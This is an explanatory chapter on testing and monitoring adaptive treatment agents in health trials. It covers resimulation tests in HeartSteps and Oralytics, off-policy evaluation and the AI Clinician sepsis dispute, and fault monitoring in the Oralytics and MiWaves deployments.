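The agent's choices can prolong a lucky or unlucky start. In *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) describe two identical arms, one of which does badly early on. The agent then tries that arm less often, which "freezes" its estimate at a low value while the other arm's estimate keeps getting more accurate, so the gap between them looks larger than it should. In HeartSteps, the agent still sent suggestions 20% of the time when its forecast was negative, so it could correct a wrong forecast, but slowly.

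### Rerunning the trial without the effect

Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare the real charts with charts from simulated trials in which there was nothing to learn. Their method has five steps:

1. **Turn "looks striking" into a score.** For user 1's pattern, the score is the share of days on which the average forecast was above zero. For user 2's, it is the share of days on which the average forecast was higher with variation at 1 than at 0. A chart counts as striking if its score is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.
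2. **Build a world without the effect.** Fit a model of each user's step counts to the trial data, then remove the effect in question. To test user 1's pattern, set all the weights for the benefit of a suggestion to zero. To test user 2's, set only the weight on variation to zero.
3. **Rerun the same agent in that world.** It starts from the same belief and meets the same locations, weather and app use as in the trial, but makes new random choices. The reward is the model's prediction plus the error that the model made at that moment in the real data.
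4. **Repeat this 500 times for every user.**
5. **Compare the real score with the simulated ones.** For scores where higher means more striking, the result is the fraction

$$p = \frac{\text{number of reruns with a score at least as high as the real one}}{500}$$

A small fraction means that the agent's random choices alone would rarely produce such a chart. To test the whole trial, the researchers count the striking charts in the real data and in each simulated trial, then compare the counts in the same way.

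### Results for HeartSteps

The analysis excludes users with too few usable days, so the number of users differs between patterns.

| Pattern | Users included | Striking charts in the trial | 500 simulated trials without the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast nearly always on one side of zero | 63 | 18 | About 20% had as many or more |
| Nearly always above zero | 63 | 17 | None had as many |
| Nearly always below zero | 63 | 1 | All had more |
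| Forecast depends on variation | 60 | 39 | None had as many |
| Forecast depends on location | 12 | 7 | None had as many |
| Forecast depends on engagement | 43 | 4 | Nearly all had as many or more |

Splitting the count by direction reverses the first row's apparent conclusion that the 18 striking charts could be luck. That row combines two kinds of chart that are not equally likely to occur by chance. When suggestions have no benefit, agents often end up with forecasts below zero, probably in part because of the threshold $\eta$. They rarely end up with forecasts nearly always above zero, yet 17 real agents did.

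The results for variation and location support the idea that the agents learned to use them, though only 12 users had enough data on location. The result for engagement doesn't, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the team might redefine that feature. Its count of 4 is also oddly near the bottom of the reruns. If engagement made no difference and the simulated world were accurate, the count should be typical of them. Perhaps the simulation produces striking charts too easily for this feature.

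For user 1, the real score was 1.0, and none of the 500 reruns reached it. Among the 18 users whose forecasts were nearly always on one side of zero, 13 had a real score that almost no reruns reached. The other five charts could more easily be due to chance. User 2's score for variation was 0, which occurred once in 500 reruns. Ghosh and colleagues show two randomly chosen reruns for user 2 and describe them as unremarkable, but one has a score of 0.088, which would count as striking under their cutoff.

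A very low fraction is evidence that the agent's forecasts responded to something in the data, but it doesn't show that a user walked more because of the agent. The pattern in user 1's chart, if real, is also a weak argument for a contextual agent, because a rule that always sends the suggestion would suit this person just as well.

### An invented example

Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples gives each of 20 patients a separate agent and calls a chart striking if the agent favours the same message on at least 90% of days. Six charts meet this definition. The developer then simulates the whole trial 1,000 times with two equally good messages. These numbers are invented.

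| Striking charts among 20 patients | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials | 39 | 137 | 229 | 243 | 182 | 103 | 45 | 22 |

On average, three charts in 20 are striking by luck. Six is twice that, but 67 of the 1,000 simulated trials had six or more, so luck would produce a result at least this high about one time in 15. If seven charts were striking, the fraction would drop to 22 in 1,000.

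The table also shows the danger of presenting only the best chart. For a patient chosen in advance, the chance of a striking chart is 15%. But 961 of the 1,000 simulated trials had at least one striking chart, so a developer who looks through all 20 charts in a trial will almost always find one.

### Choosing the pattern after looking

The HeartSteps analysis has the same problem, because Ghosh and colleagues noticed the two charts first, then defined scores to capture what was striking about them, and tested those scores on the same data. Counting striking charts across the whole trial partly solves this, because the simulated trials have just as many users to choose from. The results for single users don't account for that choice. If every user had user 2's 1 in 500 chance of such a score, a trial with 60 users would contain at least one about 11% of the time.

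Neither comparison corrects for the choice of score. The researchers could have looked for other patterns, such as a forecast that rises steadily or one that depends on two features together. They also had to choose the cutoff for "striking" and the minimum share of usable days. The paper gives this minimum as 60% in one place but implies 25% elsewhere. The researchers repeated the analysis with nine combinations of these settings. The results for the three features and for the separate directions hardly changed, but the combined result in the first row of the table depended heavily on the settings.

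Ghosh and colleagues present their exploratory analysis as a way to generate hypotheses and leave confirmatory tests to future work. A stronger test would fix the score in advance and apply it to new users. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a fifth HeartSteps deployment is in preparation, which may allow such a test.

### How far to trust the simulated world

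The reruns keep each person's good and bad days in place and change only the agent's choices, so they test whether the pattern could come from chance in which moments received a suggestion. They don't show whether the same people would respond similarly over another 90 days, or whether new users would.

This design also requires an agent that chooses at random. A UCB agent would make the same choices in every rerun, so there would be nothing to compare. Li and colleagues show this problem in an older test, which keeps the observed rewards and repeats only the agent's choices. When they gave a UCB agent two arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the test detected the difference in only 5% of trials, no higher than its false-alarm rate. Their own method also draws new rewards, so it works even for agents that don't choose at random.

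Another weakness is that the simulated world comes from data the agent collected. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows how this can distort a test. In its example, the experimenter tries two arms equally often for the first half of the trial and then uses only the better one. To test a value for one arm, a simulation also needs a success rate for the other. Using the observed rate gave false-alarm rates up to 12% higher than intended. Raising that rate slightly in the simulation solved the problem. The HeartSteps simulation also relies on estimates from the trial, so a fraction just below 5% would be weak evidence. A count that none of 500 simulated trials reached is harder to attribute to this kind of distortion.

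The model may also be wrong to assume that a suggestion has the same effect in the first week as in the twelfth, and that suggestions don't influence app use or location. Gazi and colleagues cite research in which a bandit with the wrong reward model settled on different choice probabilities each time it ran, even for the same state in the same environment. Developers should therefore repeat the test with several plausible models.

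Finally, the agent in the reruns has to match the one in the trial. In HeartSteps, sensor data sometimes arrived too late for the nightly update, so the agent learned from filled-in values, while the reruns use the corrected data. For a small number of users, the rule for converting forecasts into probabilities also changed during the trial, and the reruns leave out this change. A trace with the data and code version used for every update would have allowed an exact rerun.

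### The same test in Oralytics

Trella and colleagues applied the method to Oralytics after the trial ended in July 2024. They used data from 72 of the 79 participants because the system had saved the other seven people's data incorrectly. The agent pooled everyone's data, so the researchers did not chart each person separately. They defined 16 states, such as a morning after a week of poor brushing, and plotted the standardized advantage of a prompt in each state after every weekly update.

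They then built a simulator with a separate brushing model for each participant. In the simulator, 47.3% of sessions had no brushing, close to the 47.7% in the trial. For each of the 16 states, they removed the benefit of a prompt in that state, changing the benefit in other states as little as possible, and simulated the whole trial 500 times.

They highlight three states:

| State | Apparent lesson in the chart | Judgment after the reruns |
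|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Real |
| Morning, nearly ideal brushing, several recent prompts, app opened the day before | A prompt doesn't help | Real |
| Morning, poor brushing, several recent prompts, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

The researchers had used the third chart to illustrate apparent learning. Its line rose over the trial, but the lines in the reruns rose in much the same way.

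The second state shows why the reruns should begin with the agent's original belief. The Oralytics agent's original belief was that prompts would help people who had opened the app, so its forecast for this state began at about 0.9. Someone who saw only the first few weeks might have thought the agent had learned this from the participants. Because the reruns start at the same value, the comparison shows how the forecast changed afterwards.

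Trella and colleagues judge the 16 charts by eye and report no fractions, so readers can't tell how close each case was. The charts also aren't independent, because the agent computes all of them from the same five weights.

The simulator's model also assumes that a prompt can't make anyone brush less. The researchers set the average effect in the chosen state to zero, but the model then replaces negative effects with zero and keeps the positive ones, so the "no benefit" world can still contain a small benefit. That would make it slightly too easy to conclude that the agent had really learned that prompts don't help in the second state, and slightly too hard to confirm that they help in the first. The paper doesn't report how large this distortion is.

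### When the test finds nothing

A prompt might still help in the third Oralytics state, because the test can miss real effects, especially when the agent has gathered little data on one of the options. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simple case, with a Thompson sampling agent, 200 rounds, and success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Their rerun test detected the difference in 52% of trials.

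An agent that quickly stops using the worse option is better for the people in the trial, but it leaves less evidence. To detect a difference of 0.2 between two arms in 80% of trials, an experiment that assigns them equally needs about 200 rounds, while Thompson sampling can need about 2,000, according to Li and colleagues. An analysis that ignores the agent's influence on the data underestimates how long the trial must be. In a simulation based on an online education experiment, 2,767 participants seemed enough for Thompson sampling under an ordinary test, but the test's false-alarm rate was 7.2% instead of the intended 5%. After correcting for the agent's influence, the trial needed 4,186 participants.

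The Oralytics team therefore has no good reason to stop sending prompts in the third state. In the next trial, it would be safer to keep the probability of a prompt near one half there, so that the agent collects enough data on both options.

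## Estimating performance and reliability before deployment

The reruns in HeartSteps and Oralytics test what an agent learned from people it has already treated. Before using an agent on new patients, a hospital needs to know how reliable it is, but "reliable" can mean different things. A developer may mean that training produces an equally good agent every time. A statistician may mean that the estimate of the policy's average result is trustworthy. A doctor probably means that the agent will behave acceptably in rare, dangerous cases. An agent can be reliable in one sense but not the others. For example, thirty training runs could all produce agents that recommend the same excessive dose for patients with kidney failure.

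### Spread across training runs

Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights of a network and to choose exploratory actions. Two runs of the same program with different seeds can therefore produce agents of very different quality. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose two kinds of measure. For spread, they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the results. For risk, they use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results:

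$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\,\right]$$

Here $X$ is the result of a run, $\alpha$ is a fraction such as 0.2, and $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the value that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of results from the rest. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Survivors per 100 simulated patients in ten runs | Median | Interquartile range | Average of the worst two |
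|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 41, 78, 80, 80, 81, 82, 82, 83, 83, 84 | 81.5 | 3 | 59.5 |
| Method B | 74, 75, 75, 76, 76, 77, 77, 78, 78, 79 | 76.5 | 3 | 74.5 |

Method A has the better median and the same interquartile range, but one of its runs failed badly. The interquartile range ignores both ends of the distribution, and only the worst-case average reflects the failure.

Chan and colleagues applied both kinds of measure across training runs, across time within a run, and across repeated episodes of a trained agent. They compared five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs each. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on both kinds of measure once training had ended. Their medians were similar, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. A second comparison, on Atari games, had only five runs per game, so the average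 of the worst fifth is just the result of the worst run.

Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) defines two measures for its agents, the interquartile range across runs and the CVaR of a fixed policy's episodes. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks agents for epidemic control by measures specific to epidemics, then adds the scores from Chan and colleagues. The ranking hardly changed and the best algorithm stayed the same, which the paper treats as a reason for more confidence in the result. The two rankings were bound to agree somewhat, though, because the combined one includes the epidemic measures.

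*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) presents a tool that also lets developers watch for instability, by plotting the standard deviation of reward during training. In its example, an agent learns to balance a pole, and the standard deviation rises around episodes 650 to 670. Another chart shows that the gradients, the signals used to adjust the network, fell almost to zero in the same period. Developers can use these charts to decide which part of a run to investigate, but not to predict how a run with a different seed would turn out.

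A hospital uses one finished policy, so variation across training runs matters mainly when someone retrains the agent, for example on another year of data. Measures for a finished policy are more relevant, but they require many episodes under that policy. Without a good simulator, the only safe source of data is the records of patients whose treatment the policy did not choose.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

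Off-policy evaluation uses records gathered under one policy to estimate the average reward of another. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that made the logged choices and $\pi_1$ the policy under evaluation. For a patient with context $x$, the expected reward under $\pi_1$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$. The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by $\pi_0$, but it is now an average over choices made by the old policy. The log is a sample of those choices. A developer can therefore multiply each logged reward by the ratio of probabilities and take the average over all $n$ records:

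$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_1(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

This method is inverse-propensity weighting. Suppose the clinic's log has 1,000 decisions, and the agent chose message B with probability 0.1 each time. Of the 100 patients who got B, 60 took their tablet. To evaluate the policy "always B", the developer gives each B record a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and each A record a weight of 0. The estimated share of patients who would take their tablet under this policy is $60 \times 10 / 1{,}000 = 0.60$.

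The log has 1,000 records, but 900 of them contain no information about B. The effective sample size accounts for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

The estimate also depends on how often B was assigned. If 110 patients had been given B and 66 of them had taken their tablet, the success rate would still be 60%, but the formula would give 0.66. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ fixes this, since $660/1{,}100 = 0.60$. This version, called weighted importance sampling, introduces a small bias but reduces the standard error in the example from 0.075 to 0.049, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.70.

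The weights matter more when the agent treats patients differently. Suppose it sent B more often to healthier patients:

| | Patients | Probability of B | Got B | Took the tablet | Weight of each B record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier | 500 | 0.16 | 80 | 56 | 6.25 |
| Frailer | 500 | 0.04 | 20 | 4 | 25 |

B still worked for 60 of the 100 patients who got it. But the estimate for "always B" is now $(56 \times 6.25 + 4 \times 25)/1{,}000 = 0.45$, because B went mostly to people who were likely to take their tablet. The effective sample size drops to 64 because 20 frail patients have to represent 500.

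This correction depends on accurate logged probabilities. If the log wrongly gave 0.08 for the frail patients, the weighted estimate would be 0.53. The method also fails if $\pi_0$ never chose an action that $\pi_1$ would choose, so Oralytics kept every probability away from 0 and 1. If doctors made the logged choices, nobody recorded their probabilities, so the developer has to estimate them from the data and can miss whatever the doctors saw at the bedside.

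### Value gain on a dashboard

Some dashboards show the results of off-policy evaluation to people who have never heard of it. Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024), in *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, describe one for operators who manage offers in a mobile game. Its central figure is the "value gain" of a component $\tau$ of the bandit, such as one arm or one fact about the player:

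$$g(\tau) = v_{\pi} - v_{\tilde\pi}$$

Here $v_\pi$ is the average reward under the bandit in use, and $v_{\tilde\pi}$ is the estimated average reward under the same bandit without $\tau$. In the paper's example, an offer priced at \$0.99 has a value gain of 0.17, so the bandit earns an estimated 17 cents more per player with that offer available than without it.

The clinic can calculate the same figure for message B. Suppose that in the original log, where the agent chose B with a constant probability of 0.1, A worked for 450 of its 900 patients. The agent's overall success rate was $510/1{,}000 = 0.51$, and the estimate for "always A" is 0.50, so B's value gain is 0.01. The 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from about 0 to 0.02, so B may have contributed nothing. An operator needs to see that interval, and all three marketing professionals whom Maher and colleagues interviewed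 asked about the significance of the results.

Value gains can also be misleading when arms are alike. If two messages work equally well and much better than the rest, removing either one doesn't lower performance, because the agent can send the other. Both would have a value gain near zero, but if an operator deleted both for that reason, the agent would perform much worse.

### Why long episodes are harder

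For an episode with several decisions, the weight is a product with one ratio for each step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, a single disagreement with the logged action makes an episode's weight zero. If the two agree half the time at each of ten steps, the share of episodes that keep any weight is $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in 1,024. About ten of 10,000 patients would then count toward the estimate. At 20 steps, the share is about one in a million.

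An estimate from ten patients can be far too high or far too low. Those patients are also likely to be unusual, such as those whose treatment was so simple that any two policies would agree on it.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known case of this problem is the AI Clinician, a sepsis agent that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They developed it with data from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, describing each patient every four hours by 48 variables. Clustering grouped these descriptions into 750 states. Each action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The agent receives a reward only at the end, which is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

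The team built 500 versions of the agent from different random samples of the data. They evaluated each by weighted importance sampling on the patients left out of its sample, and kept the version with the highest lower confidence bound on estimated value. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the agent and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the agent's.

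The agent always recommends one action, so most episodes would have had a weight of zero. To avoid this, the evaluation treated the agent as if it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and took another action 1% of the time. Every episode then has some weight, but if the 1% is spread evenly over 24 other actions, a single disagreement makes an episode's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have.

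The reported values suggest that few patients did count. The evaluation discounts the final reward by 0.99 per step, and a full 72-hour record has 18 steps. A survivor with such a record scores $100 \times 0.99^{17} = 84.3$, and a patient who dies scores −84.3. If a share $m$ of patients die, the average is

$$84.3 \times (1 - 2m)$$

Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, which gives 56.6, close to the doctors' 56.9. By the same formula, the agent's 84.5 means that almost no patients would die. Records shorter than 72 hours make this calculation rough, but no choice of fluids and vasopressors could plausibly save nearly everyone with sepsis. Even the hopeful figure quoted in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians use the agent's advice, is a fall in mortality from about 13% to 5%. It seems more likely that a small number of survivors received almost all the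 weight in the agent's estimate. Reporting the effective sample size with the estimate would show whether this happened.

Choosing the best of 500 versions adds another bias. Even if all 500 were equally good, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors above the true value. The test at other hospitals guards against this bias, but not against weaknesses that both evaluations share. Komorowski and colleagues also kept the agent fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways. The agent's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these comparisons, so about a third showed no clear advantage.

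### The dispute over the evaluation

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) report in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in the original paper's chart, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions. They attribute this to the weighting. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it barely affects the agent's score if the agent would have given a different dose. An agent could therefore score well by differing from doctors in the hard cases.

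In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that the no-drug estimate draws only on patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They say the agent does not benefit in the same way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

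The reply explains the odd result, but the problem remains. Even a policy that gives drugs can benefit from the weighting if it matches the doctors' choices mainly in patients who were going to recover anyway, for reasons that the 48 variables don't capture. Because the evaluation gave real doctors a worse score than a policy no doctor would accept, a high score for the agent is only weak evidence in its favor. Other teams could deliberately evaluate the no-drug policy to check their method before trusting its other results.

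Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the agent, which recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is poor evidence about the original agent because they used 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, and showed only one patient. Komorowski and colleagues point out that this patient's doctors had also tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, so the records probably left out something relevant.

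The criticism of the four-hour steps is stronger, because vasopressors work within minutes. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers because a doctor gives the drug, the four-hour summary may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor. An agent could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) examines grouping data this way in a simulated trial.

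Both sides agree that the agent should not be deployed yet. Komorowski and colleagues describe it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and they had already called for prospective trials in their original paper.

### Finding the records behind an estimate

A reviewer can check an estimate by asking which patients produced it. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, mention a method that Gottesman and colleagues proposed in 2020, which identifies the time points with a high weight in the evaluation. For a weighted average, the calculation is simple. If $W$ is the sum of all weights, removing record $i$ lowers the estimate by

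$$\hat V - \hat V_{-i} = \frac{w_i\,(r_i - \hat V)}{W - w_i}$$

In the clinic's log with healthy and frail patients, removing one frail patient who took the tablet lowers the estimate of 0.45 by 0.014, while removing a healthy patient who took it lowers the estimate by 0.003. A display could sort the records by how much removing each one changes the estimate, so that a doctor can read the notes of the most influential patients first. If the top few turn out to be data errors or people who were barely ill, the estimate is unreliable, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

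Sometimes patient records lack the information needed to evaluate an agent. Park and colleagues trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The models predicted about equally well with the real doses, with doses of zero and with doses shuffled between patients. The models may have failed to use the dose information, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. But if doctors' doses vary too little to produce a visible difference in outcome, the same records can't be used to train an agent to choose better doses or to test whether it does.

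### A narrower question in 2025

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. This single yes-or-no question may be easier to answer from old records. They used one-hour steps and a reward that includes blood pressure and other short-term measures as well as death. Both choices address complaints that Jeter and colleagues made about the AI Clinician.

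The team tested the agent on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, whereas doctors did so in 31%. The agent's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the agent's.

This evaluation was more careful than the earlier ones. The team tested whether its method would also show an effect on an outcome vasopressin can't influence, such as whether death fell in an odd or an even hour. It also estimated how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the result. Still, the agent would have started the drug in 8,884 patients, while doctors started it in 3,186. For at least 5,698 of the patients the agent would have treated, more than half, the records show only what happened without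 the drug. The estimated benefit depends on the remaining patients and on the assumption that the recorded data explain their doctors' decisions, which a randomized trial would not need.

### Rare and dangerous cases

Even a trustworthy average reveals little about rare harm. If none of 100 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no injuries is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. An evaluation with an effective sample size of 100 therefore can't rule out an agent that seriously injures one patient in 40, so developers have to look for dangerous recommendations directly.

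*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) examined a reconstruction of the AI Clinician. The team, which included a physician, searched for two kinds of suspicious case: states where the agent recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, and patients for whom it predicted a surprisingly good outcome. For one patient of each kind, they simulated five courses of treatment under the agent and compared them with the real medical notes.

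One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. In her state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The agent recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, although her notes mentioned signs of fluid in the lungs. Doctors had chosen the agent's treatment for only six patients in that state, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who got the usual treatment, 148 survived. At that survival rate, six out of six patients would survive 60% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the agent's treatment is better. The agent could not take sample size into account.

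The other patient died of lung cancer and pneumonia. In all five simulated courses, he was alive after 90 days, and two of the courses ended within the first four hours. Fluids and vasopressors can't cure lung cancer, and none of the agent's variables would have indicated the tumour.

Two patients are weak evidence, so Ji and colleagues counted how often the patterns they had seen occurred. Among the simulated courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were still on vasopressors when they left, compared with 4.9% in the real data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharge. The team also examined the 100 states in which doctors most rarely chose the agent's treatment. Doctors' usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the agent recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them.

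They traced the early discharges to the way the data ended. The original program cut each record after 20 steps and treated the patient's stay as over, even if the patient was still critically ill. The model has no input for how long a patient has been in intensive care, so it learned to give any critically ill patient a chance of discharge at every step. The original check of the AI Clinician's simulation compared average lengths of stay, which nearly matched at 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the data. A histogram makes the fault obvious, because the real lengths form a hump while the simulated ones start high and decline steadily.

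### Three consultants and ten patients

Reading notes takes time, so another approach is to ask doctors for their own doses and compare them with the agent's automatically. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) describes a small pilot of this approach. Three intensive-care consultants saw the histories of ten patients and entered the doses they would give, with a range of uncertainty, without rating the agents. The researchers then counted how often an agent's dose fell outside all three consultants' ranges.

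| Outside all three ranges | Doctors' recorded doses | AI Clinician's model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Vasopressors | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |

The vasopressor result fits what Ji and colleagues found, but the sample is very small. The percentages are consistent with 30 decisions, and if so, the comparison between the two models is seven doses against one. Li and colleagues also developed the newer model, and they describe the pilot as a test of the procedure and say it needs more participants.

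A good score in this test means that an agent resembles doctors. An agent that only copied them would score very well without improving care, while one that had found a better treatment might score badly. The recorded doctors' fluid doses fell outside all three ranges more often than either model's, perhaps because those doctors knew things about the patient that the display didn't show. A dose that no consultant would give may be right, but somebody should read that patient's notes before the agent recommends it for anyone else.

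## Monitoring an agent in use

Even when an agent chooses well, people who depend on it can miss a message because a server runs out of memory or a phone never downloads it. Two trials of health apps in 2023 and 2024 produced an unusually detailed record of such faults. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes them one by one. A journal version, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, followed in 2026.

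| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better toothbrushing in people at risk of dental disease | Less cannabis use at ages 18 to 25 |
| Dates | September 2023 to July 2024 | March to May 2024 |
| Participants | 79, for 70 days each | 122, for 30 days each |
| Decisions | Two a day, up to 11,060 in all | Two a day, up to 7,320 in all |
| Agent's updates | Weekly | Daily |
| Reward | Brushing quality minus a penalty for too many prompts | Use of the app and its suggestions, scored 0 to 3 |
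| Source of data | A toothbrush and an app that outside companies ran | The team's own app |

In both trials the agent decided whether to send a prompt, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and every participant had the app.

### From toothbrush to message

An Oralytics prompt depended on a chain of programs, which Trella and colleagues set out in their paper on the deployed agent:

1. The toothbrush records a session and uploads it to a commercial cloud service through its dock.
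2. A coordinating program, the controller, collects the brushing data and the records of app use.
3. Each morning the agent requests these data, matches rewards to earlier decisions and works out each participant's current state.
4. The agent calculates the probabilities and draws a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days.
5. The controller takes the schedule and makes it available to the app.
6. When the participant next opens the app, it downloads the schedule and passes the prompts to the phone's notification system.

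The agent does only steps 3 and 4, and its learning rule runs once a week. The other steps can fail while its beliefs look normal. At the start of the chain, poor docking and bad wireless connections delayed some brushing data. Other data was permanently lost because the toothbrush had no storage, as Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*. On a chart, a lost session looks like a missed brushing unless the display also shows when the toothbrush last uploaded data.

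A participant who hasn't opened the app for more than two weeks gets prompts at a fixed probability of 0.5, because the old schedule on their phone contains only that value for those dates. The agent has stopped personalizing for this person, but no program has failed and no alarm goes off. Operators could spot this if the dashboard showed the age of the schedule on each phone.

MiWaves sent participants' answers and app-use data through a shorter chain, first to the team's own controller and then to the agent. The phones stored no backup schedule, so each decision required a working controller.

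### Red, yellow and green faults

Both teams sorted possible faults into three levels before the trial.

| Level | Meaning | Examples of checks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | The fault spoils participants' experience or the data for later analysis | Oralytics: seven days with no prompts or with a prompt at every decision; data not saved. MiWaves: prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of one person's decisions in seven days; a probability outside 0.2 to 0.8 | Immediate email to the developers, alert on the staff dashboard, urgent repair |
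| Yellow | The agent can't learn or personalize | Missing or unreadable data, a failed update, a lost database connection | The same email and alert, a fallback, less urgent repair |
| Green | Analysts need to know about the fault | Records of crashes, restarts and faults in other programs | A written note of the time, the people and decisions affected, and the repair |

The Oralytics team had little time to build its system. The team listed nine broad checks, and staff looked for red faults by hand. The MiWaves team automated this work, with five red checks and 66 numbered yellow errors.

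The check that probabilities fall between 0.2 and 0.8 finds only numerical errors and corrupted values, because the agent's formula can't produce a value outside that range. If the right probability is 0.3 and the agent returns 0.6, the check misses the error.

### Fallbacks

A fallback turns some red faults into yellow ones, because participants still get a treatment while the developers repair the agent. Oralytics had three:

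- If a phone can't get a new schedule, it uses the last one it saved.
- If the agent can't build a schedule, the program sends a prompt with probability 0.5 at each decision.
- If the data for an update are missing or malformed, the agent stores them without learning from them.

In MiWaves, the controller sent prompts with probability 0.5 if the agent didn't respond. If an update failed, the agent kept its previous policy.

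Choosing each option with probability 0.5 is a suitable fallback when both are harmless. It requires no information about the participant, and the two options can still be compared later if the log marks those decisions. Random choice would be indefensible for a blood-pressure drug, where a safer fallback would be to tell the doctor that the agent has no recommendation.

Some red faults have no fallback, such as when the database fails to save a value. Also, a check that counts a week's prompts can't trigger an alert until the week is over.

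Trella and colleagues report that the Oralytics agent was down on 16 and 17 November 2023, affecting 23 people, and again on 24 and 25 January 2024, affecting 24. Together with smaller faults, these outages triggered fallbacks on 109 of 5,530 participant-days, or about 2%. On 94 of those participant-days, phones relied on saved schedules. The extra work of producing 70 days of prompts every morning therefore helped mainly during these two outages.

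### What the checks caught and what staff saw

As the Oralytics trial gained participants, the agent exceeded the controller's limit on requests per minute, and the controller began returning empty responses. An automatic check found that the agent couldn't read one participant's app data and emailed the developers, who worked out a more efficient way of making requests. An entry in the dated list seems to match this fault and runs for six days. Automatic checks also caught the two outages and three lost connections to the agent's database. Restarting the database restored the connection each time, but the team had not found the cause when it published its account.

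Staff noticed on their dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The agent had built the schedules correctly, but the controller hadn't waited long enough to collect them all and had sent blank ones to some participants. According to Trella and colleagues, the controller's developers fixed this the next business day.

The automatic checks missed the fault because they covered only the agent's own work, which was correct. The saved schedules apparently didn't help either, since each affected phone had received a new but empty schedule. The team classed the fault as green because it lay outside the agent, although it was as bad as a red fault for the participants, who got no prompts.

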